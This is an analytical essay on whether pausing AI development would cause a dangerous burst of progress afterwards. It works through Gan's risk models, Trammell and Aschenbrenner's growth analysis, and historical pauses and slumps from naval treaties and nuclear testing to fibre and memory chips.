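Gan isolates the effect of the pause by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory pauses for 12 months at the first milestone, then restarts at its usual research share with four times the compute. The pause adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the laboratory's existing system isn't very dangerous. The danger from steps is unchanged. After restarting, the laboratory passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly, which subtracts 0.201 from the hazard. The probability of catastrophe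 falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

So in this model, the burst that critics of a pause fear lowers the risk. By the same formula, a 24-month pause leads to a sharper burst and lowers the probability by about 9.6 percentage points.

A 12-month pause raises the probability if it begins after month 12.8, because the laboratory then spends a year with a system that is already dangerous. If the stretch between the milestones takes 36 months at full speed, a pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.30 points, and a pause raises it if it begins after month 30.

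This result depends on danger rising steeply with capability. If every level were equally dangerous per month, a pause would always add risk, because the laboratory would take longer overall. Gan also stops counting risk at the second milestone, on the assumption that AI still under human control by then can help keep its successors safe. If the danger continued, rushing to that milestone would look less attractive. The size of the effect also depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by only about 1.2 percentage points.

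In this setting, slowing down evenly is less safe than a pause followed by a burst of progress. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

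The ranking changes when safety research works. If a 12-month pause moves the freed compute into safety research, the probability falls to about 20 percent, even with the best timing, when the laboratory restarts at its usual research share, and to 15 percent when it instead follows its original path a year late. The slower restart gives safety researchers more months to work before the most dangerous systems arrive. Both effects are far larger than 4.72 points, so the value of a pause in Gan's model depends much more on what researchers learn than on the burst.

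### When a faster restart adds danger

Gan assumes that the danger from steps rises in proportion to speed. A laboratory moving twice as fast faces twice the danger from steps each month, but for half as many months, so the total is the same. Concern about an overhang therefore depends on a different assumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a more general case. They assume that the monthly danger from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). The total danger over a fixed stretch of progress is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Speed makes no difference to this total if ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, and going faster is safer if ζ is less than 1. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous and halves the number of months, so the total danger doubles.

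The next table shows how this would change Gan's result. The figures are again this reference's own calculations. They assume that safety research achieves nothing, the pause begins at the first milestone, and compute doubles every six months. When the laboratory moves at full speed, each step is as dangerous as in Gan's model. Only the effect of extra speed on that danger differs.

| How the monthly danger from steps varies with speed | Effect of a 12-month pause on the probability of catastrophe | Effect of a 24-month pause |
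|---|---|---|
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | Falls by 4.7 points | Falls by 9.6 points |
| ζ = 1.5 | Falls by 1.1 points | Rises by 0.5 points |
| ζ = 2 | Rises by 2.7 points | Rises by 10.4 points |

A 12-month pause becomes harmful at a ζ of about 1.6, and a 24-month pause at just under 1.5. Both thresholds are above 1 because a faster restart still reduces the danger per month, and the extra danger from steps must exceed that reduction before the pause does harm. The longer pause has the lower threshold because the burst that follows it is sharper.

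Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and there are arguments on both sides. If each new system carries its own fixed risk, the total risk from ten systems is the same whether they arrive in one year or five. The economist Charles Jones models risky technology this way, comparing each advance to a round of Russian roulette.

But if evaluators need two months to examine a system and a new one arrives every month, companies will release some without a proper examination. Several new systems could also interact in ways that nobody would have seen if they had arrived one by one. These are good reasons to think that ζ exceeds 1 once progress outpaces testing, though they don't show that it reaches 1.6. Comparing the number of serious incidents per new model across periods with different release rates would be a start on measuring ζ.

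Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider policymakers who optimally tighten safety rules as progress speeds up. Danger then has to rise even more steeply with speed before acceleration does harm. This result is less reassuring after a pause than in general, because it assumes policymakers adjust the rules continuously, while the fear about overhang is that progress would jump before anyone had time to react.

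Their analysis of danger per month also weighs against staying paused forever, because as long as some danger remains each month, a society that never moves on will eventually suffer a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the first-milestone system carries a danger of about 2.8 percent a year if safety research achieves nothing. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. This conclusion concerns technology as a whole over the long run, where growth also brings protective technologies and the wealth to pay for safety, so it is weak evidence about whether a two-year halt to one technology would be worthwhile.

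### How growing compute shortens the warning time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies the same equations to two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The trailing country advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for about 81 percent of the trailing country's progress at first.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes 12 months to close its six-month lag, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows and must rely on its own slow research for the last part.

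This catch-up time shrinks during a joint pause because the follower's compute keeps growing. It falls to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and to 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the secret programme would be in time if it started when the pause did, but too late if it started a year later.

Copying weakens the effect, because it doesn't get faster as compute grows. A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying only on its own research, would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 1.22 months after two years. Agreements between close rivals would therefore need much faster detection from the first day.

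How long the agreement can last depends heavily on how fast compute grows. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If compute doubled every three months, that would happen after 10.9 months. If compute didn't grow at all, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. Limits on new chips would thus make a treaty easier to enforce, as well as reducing the burst at its end.

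These dates depend even more on judgment than the results for a single laboratory do. The lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chooses what survival, strategic control and monitoring are worth to each country. The outcome is sensitive to such assumptions. When Gan uses the scenario's own high catastrophe risks instead of milder ones, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that is likely to end in disaster. Its threat to respond isn't believable until month 6.1, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

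Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which it might not be. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen position, but then has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches the second milestone in 3.6 months, before the follower does. In this case, the leader's unused chips let it regain the lead, but they also make progress extremely fast once the pause ends.

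## What happened after past bans and moratoria

In Gan's equations, a laboratory restarts at a higher speed only if its compute grew during the stop. Past cases in which governments and scientific bodies halted work on other technologies and later let it resume offer a rough check on this. The evidence is thin and mixed. After a pause of nearly three years in nuclear testing, the Soviet Union carried out about as many tests as it would have without the pause. After the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, the American fleet grew very rapidly only once war came. Two pauses in biology ended with no visible rebound.

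### Heninger's search for earlier cases

Heninger's survey for AI Impacts used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. An earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological jumps added 21 case studies, most of which show record performance over time. Together they gave Heninger several hundred graphs to look through.

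Heninger looked for technologies that had followed a clear trend, halted because of an outside cause, and then returned to the trend because their inputs had improved. These criteria ruled out fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators, which had stalled for technical reasons. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The land speed record was the closest match to overhang. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The record then rose from about 394 miles per hour, where it had stood since 1947, to more than 600 by the end of 1965. Heninger's explanation fits overhang well. The Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, and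 a jet-powered car first set the record in 1963.

The land speed record is still a weak precedent. It did not quite return to its 1920 to 1940 trend, and another pause followed. Very few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother. The war also ended 18 years before the burst began, so it explains only part of the wait. For the rest of that time, drivers were free to go faster but lacked a suitable engine, which is closer to a technical plateau than to a ban.

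Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, looks like a better test. Manufacturing improved a lot in those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol, so it might have become much cheaper as soon as the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. But the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, so the drop in drinking is weak evidence about prices.

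For nuclear power, there are only predictions of what would happen if restrictions were loosened. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules helped to reverse the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope costs would fall about tenfold, to their 1960s level. Nobody expects deregulation to make reactors about a million times cheaper, as they would be by now if the old trend had continued, though such a steep trend would probably have flattened anyway. One reader of the survey replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But that reader did not expect a full recovery, because the workforce and factories that would have grown up around those reactors do not exist.

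The survey's negative result is less informative than several hundred graphs might suggest, because only graphs with an outside interruption can show what follows one, and Heninger does not say how many had one. Many graphs contained a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but some of those pauses had technical causes. Heninger's companion page, *Examples of progress for a particular technology stopping*, concludes that stagnation is not unusual and lists regulation among its causes. Estimating how often progress rebounds after a ban would also require counting the bans that were not followed by a rebound.

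### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to prevent an arms race at sea. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty limited the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The signatories also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended this "battleship holiday" to the end of 1936. The United States gave up 30 large warships that it had built or planned, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

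Many related technologies kept advancing. Navies built cruisers up to the size limit, modernised their old battleships and learned to use aircraft carriers. Aircraft designers moved from biplanes to fast monoplanes.

Battleship suppliers had much less work. In 1926, a British member of parliament pointed out that the country had five armour-plate plants when one could meet its needs until 1931 (Hansard, 1926). Asked whether the government was persuading manufacturers to keep the plants and their technical staff, the minister replied that it had already taken the necessary steps. A government that expects a pause to end may therefore pay to maintain idle capacity that the market would not support.

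The battleship-building holiday ended gradually, with plenty of warning. In August 1934, The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* counted six modern battleships built or under construction in Germany, France and Italy, and concluded that the holiday was over. Italy had resumed battleship construction that year with two ships, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, and France responded with a new one in 1935. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its withdrawal took effect two years later. The United States began building battleships again in 1937.

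The American figures below come from the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-*. "Surface warships" here means battleships, cruisers, destroyers and frigates.

| Active US Navy ships | July 1923 | July 1936 | June 1939 | December 1941 | August 1945 | June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 18 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
| Fleet carriers | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 28 | 15 |
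| Surface warships | 134 | 147 | 178 | 225 | 833 | 226 |
| All ships | 365 | 322 | 394 | 790 | 6,768 | 1,248 |

The fleet was only 22 percent larger in June 1939 than in 1936. It should have grown faster after the treaties lapsed if they had been holding back a large backlog. Battleships take years to build, so their unchanged number is weak evidence, but the navy could have built destroyers faster than it did. The enormous growth came after the United States entered the war in December 1941. It was not merely a return to the old trend, because the number of active surface warships fell by almost three quarters within a year of Japan's surrender.

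A lack of money had also held the American navy back. In 1934, Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits but did not fund it. This implies that the fleet was still below those limits, and so they were not what had stopped the country from building more ships.

### The dispute over naval tonnage

A reader proposed the naval treaties as an example Heninger had not considered. The reader pointed out that the number of American carriers grew many times over during World War II, and that aircraft had kept improving while the treaties limited ships. Heninger then found tonnage figures for the world's navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power's.

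A naval history blogger persuaded Heninger not to trust those figures, objecting that the data mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and were in places wrong by a factor of about ten. The dataset was probably the one Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, since it covers the same years. They say they counted only active warships above certain thresholds of size and armament, so if this was the dataset, the problem was more in the entries than in the design. In *Naval Data Project*, Crisher now tells researchers to use a second version, which corrects errors in the first. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the revised data to 2025, and Heninger's comparison would be easy to repeat with it.

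Heninger also objects that an industrial country's tonnage mostly reflects how much it chooses to spend on its navy, a problem that better data would not remove. British budgets support this objection. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Britain's official history of war production, gives annual spending on equipment and stores for each armed service. Between the years ending in March 1934 and March 1939, the navy's spending rose fourfold, from £20.9 million to £82.9 million. The army's rose almost tenfold and the air force's nearly twelvefold, although the naval treaties had restricted neither. The navy had less catching up to do, but the comparison suggests that fear of Germany mattered more than the end of the treaties.

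British naval rearmament was still substantial. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* reports that 545,000 tons of naval vessels were under construction by the end of 1938, equal to more than a quarter of the fleet's existing strength. The chapter nevertheless concludes that naval rearmament was slow and limited compared with the air force's, mainly because the Treasury would not pay for more.

Fifteen years of very few orders had also left Britain short of the specialised capacity it needed to build battleships quickly. According to Navy General Board, the practical bottleneck when Britain wanted more of them in 1936 and 1937 was the time needed to make heavy guns. For one of these ships, HMS Vanguard, the navy reused 15-inch gun turrets from the First World War, and the ship did not enter service until 1946.

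### More ships or better ships

Even a clear surge in shipbuilding would be catch-up in quantity, whereas the fear about AI is about catch-up in performance. One can happen without the other, and there was little of either for battleships.

The US Navy completed 59 battleships, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, with 49 from the building period of 1888 to 1922 and ten from that of 1937 to 1944. The rate was about 1.4 a year in both periods. The navy had wanted more in the later period, but it cancelled or suspended another seven because aircraft carriers had by then taken over the battleship's main role. By the time a pause ends, demand for what it stopped can be gone, and the money then goes to a successor.

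Gun size had grown from 10 inches in the first American battleship to 16 inches in those completed in the 1920s, and it was still 16 inches in the last ones. But speed rose from about 21 knots in the battleships of the early 1920s to about 33 in the fastest of the later ones. Some of that improvement was already possible before the treaty, since the battle cruisers that the United States cancelled in 1922 would have been about as fast, though with much thinner armour.

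The best evidence of a leap is the battleship Yamato, which Japan began building in November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired. It had 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty maximum. But Britain had designed battleships with 18-inch guns in 1921 and dropped them because of the treaty, so Yamato's guns were roughly the size designers had reached 16 years earlier. The ship was considerably larger than the British design, so there was some catch-up, but a return to the old trend would have meant larger guns as well.

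### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of October 1958, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. Britain also observed the moratorium, which the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* dates from November 1958 to September 1961. The three governments had not signed a treaty, and nobody inspected the test sites.

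The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions, but weapons laboratories could still design new bombs and factories could still make existing types. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, from about 7,300 warheads to about 22,200, according to figures the US government later declassified. Both sides also kept developing missiles.

The nuclear testing moratorium ended suddenly. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) dates its end to a Kremlin announcement on 31 August 1961, and Soviet tests resumed the next day. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 16 Soviet tests in 1957, 34 in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 59 in 1961 (all in the last four months), and 79 in 1962.

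Those figures are close to full catch-up. If the Soviet Union had kept testing at its 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests in the four years from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all within 16 months. The benchmark is uncertain because 1958 was an unusually busy year. At the average rate for 1957 and 1958, the total would have been 100, and the Soviet Union would have more than caught up. If testing had kept growing as it did between those two years, 138 tests would have fallen short of the total expected without a pause.

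The explosions also became far larger. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, estimate that Soviet tests released 285.4 megatons in total, 220 of them in 1961 and 1962. All earlier Soviet tests together had released about 27. The next table, from the Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, shows how brief the surge was.

| Period | Soviet tests | Largest test (megatons) | Total yield (megatons) |
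|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1955 | 22 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1956–1960 | 61 | 2.9 | 24.5 |
| 1961–1965 | 163 | 50 | 229.8 |
| 1966–1970 | 87 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

The largest Soviet test after the moratorium was 17 times as powerful as any Soviet test before it. By that measure, performance jumped along with the number of tests, but explosive power is a poor guide to a weapon's quality. The 50-megaton bomb was too large to be of much military use, and the Soviet Union never deployed it. The leap was also due in good part to politics. The Berlin Wall had gone up two weeks before the Kremlin announced that it would resume testing, and enormous explosions were a way to intimidate the West.

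Norris and Cochran classify 445 of the Soviet Union's 559 military tests as attempts to develop or improve weapons. A halt to testing therefore left designers with ideas they could not try out, much as a cap on large training runs would leave AI researchers with methods they could not test at full scale. The burst shows that a well-prepared organisation can work through a backlog of experiments quickly. We cannot tell from it how much Soviet weapons improved, or whether they ended up as good as they would have been with uninterrupted testing.

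The Soviet Union must have prepared before announcing that it would resume testing, because it detonated the 50-megaton bomb only 60 days after the announcement and carried out 59 tests in four months. The United States was slower to recover. It resumed testing in mid-September 1961, and its official count is 77 tests in 1958, ten in 1961 and 96 in 1962. At the 1958 rate, it would have carried out 308 tests from 1959 to 1962, about three times as many as it did. Even at the lower average rate for 1957 and 1958, it would have carried out more than twice as many.

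The same moratorium was followed by full catch-up in one country and partial catch-up in the other. The country that chose when to end it could prepare, which is a reason to worry about an AI treaty that one party can leave overnight. Requiring notice before withdrawal and inspecting for preparations as well as the banned activity would reduce that advantage.

The burst ended partly because the three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Testing then moved underground. From 1966 to 1970, the Soviet Union carried out about 17 tests a year, half its 1958 rate.

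### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The request covered only certain types of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, although AI Impacts describes it as a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. The academy had no power to enforce the request, but scientists complied.

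The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to keep some experiments off limits and to do others only under specified precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before the pause.

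Researchers could keep improving their methods for cutting, joining and reading DNA throughout this period. Progress after Asilomar was fast, and by 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin. But biologists had invented the basic technique only in the early 1970s, so progress had no established trend to return to. A new field often grows quickly with or without a pause. AI Impacts gives no counts of experiments before and after, and a seven-month pause would barely show in annual figures.

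The later pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause did not apply to foreign or privately funded laboratories, and general genetic tools kept getting cheaper.

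The US pause on funding gain-of-function research initially affected 21 projects, and NIH exempted ten of them before lifting it in December 2017. The government then began reviewing each risky proposal before funding it, and by early 2019 it had approved two, both on bird flu. The restart was slow, but two projects are too few to show a trend. The scientists also depended on public grants, so they could not rush ahead when the pause ended, as an AI company with its own chips and a licence to resume could.

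Both pauses ended with new rules about which experiments could go ahead. They are therefore useful precedents for a pause followed by step-by-step approval, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if all restrictions ended on one day.

### How far the record applies to AI

Of the four cases, which are the naval treaties, the test moratorium and the two pauses in biology, only the test moratorium led to a strong rebound that is hard to explain without the pause. Even in a random sample, one rebound in four would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying frequency from below 1 percent to about 81 percent, and these cases are not a random sample. Historians remember the dramatic cases, and databases over-represent technologies with long, tidy records. Bans that never ended, such as those on human cloning, cannot show what happens after a ban is lifted, though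 anyone who believes that bans usually last would count them as evidence against a sudden jump.

None of these technologies had an input that improved as fast as AI chips. If the machinery and materials for battleships had improved by 3 percent a year, they would have been about 51 percent better after 14 years of naval limits. AI chips have recently gained that much in performance per dollar in about one year. A long pause in a slow-moving technology may therefore build up less unused potential than a short pause in AI, so the lack of a jump in battleships is only weak evidence that AI would not jump.

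A halt in AI training would also affect suppliers differently from a halt in battleship building. Armour-plate plants had few customers apart from navies, so most of them sat idle when battleship building stopped. AI chips would still have buyers during a halt in training, much as airlines and air forces kept buying jet engines while hardly anyone was building faster cars. Jet engines led to the closest case to overhang in Heninger's survey, so the history of suppliers with other customers is a little more worrying than the survey's overall result.

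The test moratorium is also the best guide to which part of an AI rebound would come first. Developers with plenty of chips could probably carry out a backlog of large training runs within months, as the Soviet Union did with its tests. None of the four cases measures anything close to how much capability those runs would add.

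## What happened after past technical plateaus and investment slumps

Industries also slow down without a ban, because a technology reaches its limits or because investors stop paying for growth. The aftermath has varied widely. Optical fibre and particle accelerators stalled for technical reasons, then improved quickly once engineers had new designs. The telecoms crash that began in 2000 left so much spare cable in the ground that carriers still had plenty in 2007. The memory-chip slump of 2022 and 2023 also began with a glut, but within about two years the industry had a severe shortage.

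### Two technologies that ran into their own limits

The optical fibre graph looks more like the usual sketch of overhang than any other graph in Heninger's survey. It shows how much data a fibre can carry, multiplied by how far the signal can travel. This measure rose along a clear trend, stalled, and then rose fast enough to return to the trend, which continued for at least another decade.

The pause had a technological cause. The long-run trend is made up of a series of S-curves, one for each generation of fibre systems. Each generation improved slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off as the design approached its limits. Most new generations needed only one significant change, but the fourth needed three at the same time, so it took longer to arrive than the others and brought a bigger improvement.

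Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern. The record collision energy from 1920 to 2010 forms three S-curves, which run from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Gains from each design shrank until somebody came up with a new one.

Heninger sets both cases aside as a different concern because no outside restriction caused the pauses. During the fibre plateau, engineers were free to build what they liked but did not yet have all the changes they needed. By Stein-Perlman's definition, there was little overhang for most of that time, because nobody could have jumped ahead just by deciding to.

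The two cases are still evidence against the idea that plateaus end gently. If an AI plateau ended only when several missing methods were all ready, progress on the first few might barely raise the best models' scores, and the last one could then bring the benefits of them all at once. But Heninger was looking for graphs with this shape, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often plateaus end this way. A steep section of a 90-year graph can also represent many years of work, which would give regulators far more time than the few months they might have with AI.

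### The telecoms crash

The new fibre technology soon contributed to a financial bubble. Its main advance was wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals through one fibre at different wavelengths of light. The first such systems reached the market in 1996, according to Jeff Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the investment boom to 1997 and of the bust to 2000.

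Investors believed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days or so. The trade magazine Laser Focus World reports that an industry association traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from the telecoms company WorldCom. Traffic may have grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, but after that it doubled only about once a year.

In *What caused the telecom crash*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko compares supply with demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, and better equipment multiplied what each fibre could carry by 100, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

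Demand grew so slowly because the Internet was still a small part of the network. By Odlyzko's estimates for 1997, the Internet used 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100 percent a year. Private business lines used 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, while telephone calls used the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. At those rates, total demand would grow almost exactly fourfold in four years.

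Noam (2006) writes that the industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and that when the bubble burst, capital investment dropped by half and telecoms research and development "withered". Hecht reports that JDS Uniphase, a large maker of optical components, cut its staff by more than half from their peak number. Attendance at the main research conference on optical fibre fell from 37,806 in 2001 to 15,023 in 2003. That was still about 50 percent more than in 1999, so the field lost most of what it had gained in the last two years of the boom.

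Odlyzko notes, however, that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising and that the real crash was among telecoms companies' suppliers. The telecoms slump therefore resembled an AI plateau in which developers keep earning money from existing models but stop paying for expansion.

The surplus also discouraged companies from developing better technology, because customers with hundreds of idle fibres have little reason to pay for more capacity on each one. By about 2003, according to Laser Focus World, few customers were buying the techniques for expanding capacity that companies had promoted heavily during the bubble. One technique used an additional band of wavelengths, and its only significant customer was Japan's NTT, which needed it because of the type of fibre in its network.

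### How much fibre was idle, and for how long

TeleGeography, a firm that tracks telecoms networks, estimated in about 2003 that only 10 percent of fibres carried any traffic, and that those fibres used 10 percent of their available channels. These figures imply that carriers had installed the equipment to use about 1 percent of the potential capacity. The estimate for Europe was 1.8 percent. Undersea cables had less spare capacity, and those across the Atlantic used about 22 percent of their potential.

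These percentages overstate the waste. Digging a trench and getting the right to dig it cost much more than the fibre, so it made sense for carriers to bury cables with up to 432 strands and leave most of them dark. National averages also hide large differences between companies. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* points out that newer carriers had a lot of spare capacity while some established ones were close to running out on certain routes.

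Dark fibre was also far from ready to use. In 2001 the carrier Qwest told regulators that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Laying the fibre therefore covered only a third to a half of the cost of a working connection.

Even so, *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002) reports that wholesale prices had fallen by more than 90 percent in two to three years on most routes, and that many companies were selling capacity for 99 percent less than when they built their networks. Bankruptcies did not stop the decline, because the cables stayed in the ground. A company that emerged from bankruptcy might have acquired its network for a tenth of the construction cost, so it could undercut competitors that still had debts to pay.

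How long the surplus lasted depends on whether one counts equipped capacity or bare fibre. One analyst estimated that Internet traffic was using 5 to 15 percent of equipped backbone capacity in about 2002. Starting from 10 percent, traffic growing by 85 to 100 percent a year would have filled that capacity in a little under four years. Later market reports fit that estimate. In 2005, Data Center Knowledge quoted TeleGeography as saying that prices on some major American routes had been levelling off for almost a year. *Bandwidth Glut Almost Over?* reports that around 2006 many major long-distance carriers were lighting more fibre or adding wavelengths, but only as they needed them. Prices fell by just 10 to 20 percent in 2007 (*Average Capacity Prices Dropped 10 to 20% in 2007*, 2008).

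The surplus of bare fibre lasted much longer. According to eWEEK's *Study* (2001), the consultancy TeleChoice forecast in September 2001 that traffic would use up most of the available bandwidth on major American routes within three years. Even the equipped capacity took longer than that to fill. In early 2007, Odlyzko said that all the Internet traffic in the United States would fit into one or two strands of fibre, while most routes had hundreds. *No Information Super Traffic Jam?* (2007) quotes this in reply to a prediction that video would overwhelm the Internet by the end of that year.

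TeleGeography reported that international bandwidth grew by 52 percent a year. If demand grew at that rate and carriers were using 1 percent of potential capacity in 2003, filling the rest would have taken about 11 years. Better equipment kept raising potential capacity, so the surplus could have lasted longer.

Telecoms companies therefore had a huge stock of unused capacity at very low prices, but Internet traffic did not surge, and its growth in the United States slowed from 100 percent in 2001 to 85 percent in 2002. According to Laser Focus World, the bottleneck was the access network, which connects homes and offices to the long-distance lines. Traffic could grow only as fast as people got better connections, and the spread of home broadband eventually gave carriers a reason to put more fibre into use.

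The unused fibre is the best historical evidence that a large stock of unused inputs need not produce a jump. It applies most directly to an AI plateau caused by diminishing returns, and is less reassuring about the end of a legal pause, when developers might have both the chips and the methods. A single AI company can also decide to use a hundred times more compute, whereas no single customer could have filled the world's fibre.

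### The memory-chip slump

Memory chips went through a similar cycle much faster. DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off, both sold very well during the pandemic, and manufacturers added capacity. Demand then returned to normal. By early 2023, prices had fallen by more than half from their 2022 peak, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple memory chip supplier SK Hynix posts record US$1.4 billion loss*. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* puts memory inventories in the first quarter of 2023 at 31 weeks, which it calls massive.

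The three largest manufacturers responded differently.

| Company | Output | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Expected share of DRAM capacity in use to fall from 92 to 82 percent between the first and second quarters of 2023 | Planned to cut 2023 spending by more than half |
| Micron | Cut the number of silicon wafers it started processing by about 20 percent | Planned further cuts |
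| Samsung | Planned no production cut as of February 2023 | Planned to stay near the 2022 level of 53.1 trillion won, 47.9 trillion of it for semiconductors |

The SK Hynix figures come from an analysis by the market researcher TrendForce, republished by TechPowerUp, and from Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix to Halve CapEx Amid Drop in Memory Demand*. TechPowerUp also carried Micron's announcement. Samsung's plans appear in KED Global's *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade*. After holding out, Samsung announced an output cut in April 2023, but it did not cut investment sharply as the others did. According to SemiWiki, it was the only memory manufacturer that kept spending more than it needed to maintain its existing factories.

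Cutting production works quickly but not immediately. In Supply Chain Connect's *Understanding the 2023 Chip Market Collapse* (2023), the industry analyst Jim Handy explains that wafers already on the production line take about a quarter to finish. Cutting wafer production by a given percentage also reduces memory output by a smaller percentage. Still, the glut was over by 2024, when TechInsights says conditions had returned to normal. It took about a year to clear, compared with roughly four years for the equipped part of the telecoms surplus.

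### How far the slump explains the later shortage

In the same article, Handy predicted a "real shortage in 2025", because cuts in capital spending usually leave the industry with too little capacity about two years later. The forecast did not mention AI. The shortage came in 2025 as predicted, which is good evidence that the cuts helped cause it.

But Handy also expected the next collapse in about 2026, and there was a shortage instead. In July 2026, Samsung said it expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports a similar outlook from Samsung and SK Hynix in October. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, told Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, that supply and demand were unlikely to balance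 before late 2028. These companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but IDC (2026), a market research firm, also expects the imbalance to continue beyond 2027 in key parts of the market. An ordinary recovery from a one-year cut in spending would not last that long.

Suppose that the industry would normally have raised memory output by 20 percent in a year and that the cuts during the slump halved this increase. Output in later years would have been about 8 percent lower than without the cuts. If the cuts had prevented the increase altogether, output would have been about 17 percent lower. The true effect was probably nearer the smaller figure, since Samsung kept investing. The slump also did not cause all of the missing capacity, because SemiWiki finds that manufacturers had already invested less in expansion during the upturn that ended in 2022 than during the one that ended in 2018.

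AI could easily have had an effect at least as large. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips and takes three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*. If manufacturers moved a fifth of their wafers to high-bandwidth memory, they would make 20 percent less ordinary DRAM and about 13 percent less DRAM overall. AI data centres also buy a lot of ordinary memory. Deloitte expects the largest data-centre operators to spend about 30 percent of their data-centre budgets on memory in 2026 and about 36 percent in 2027. Demand from AI has kept growing, while the slump reduced capacity only once.

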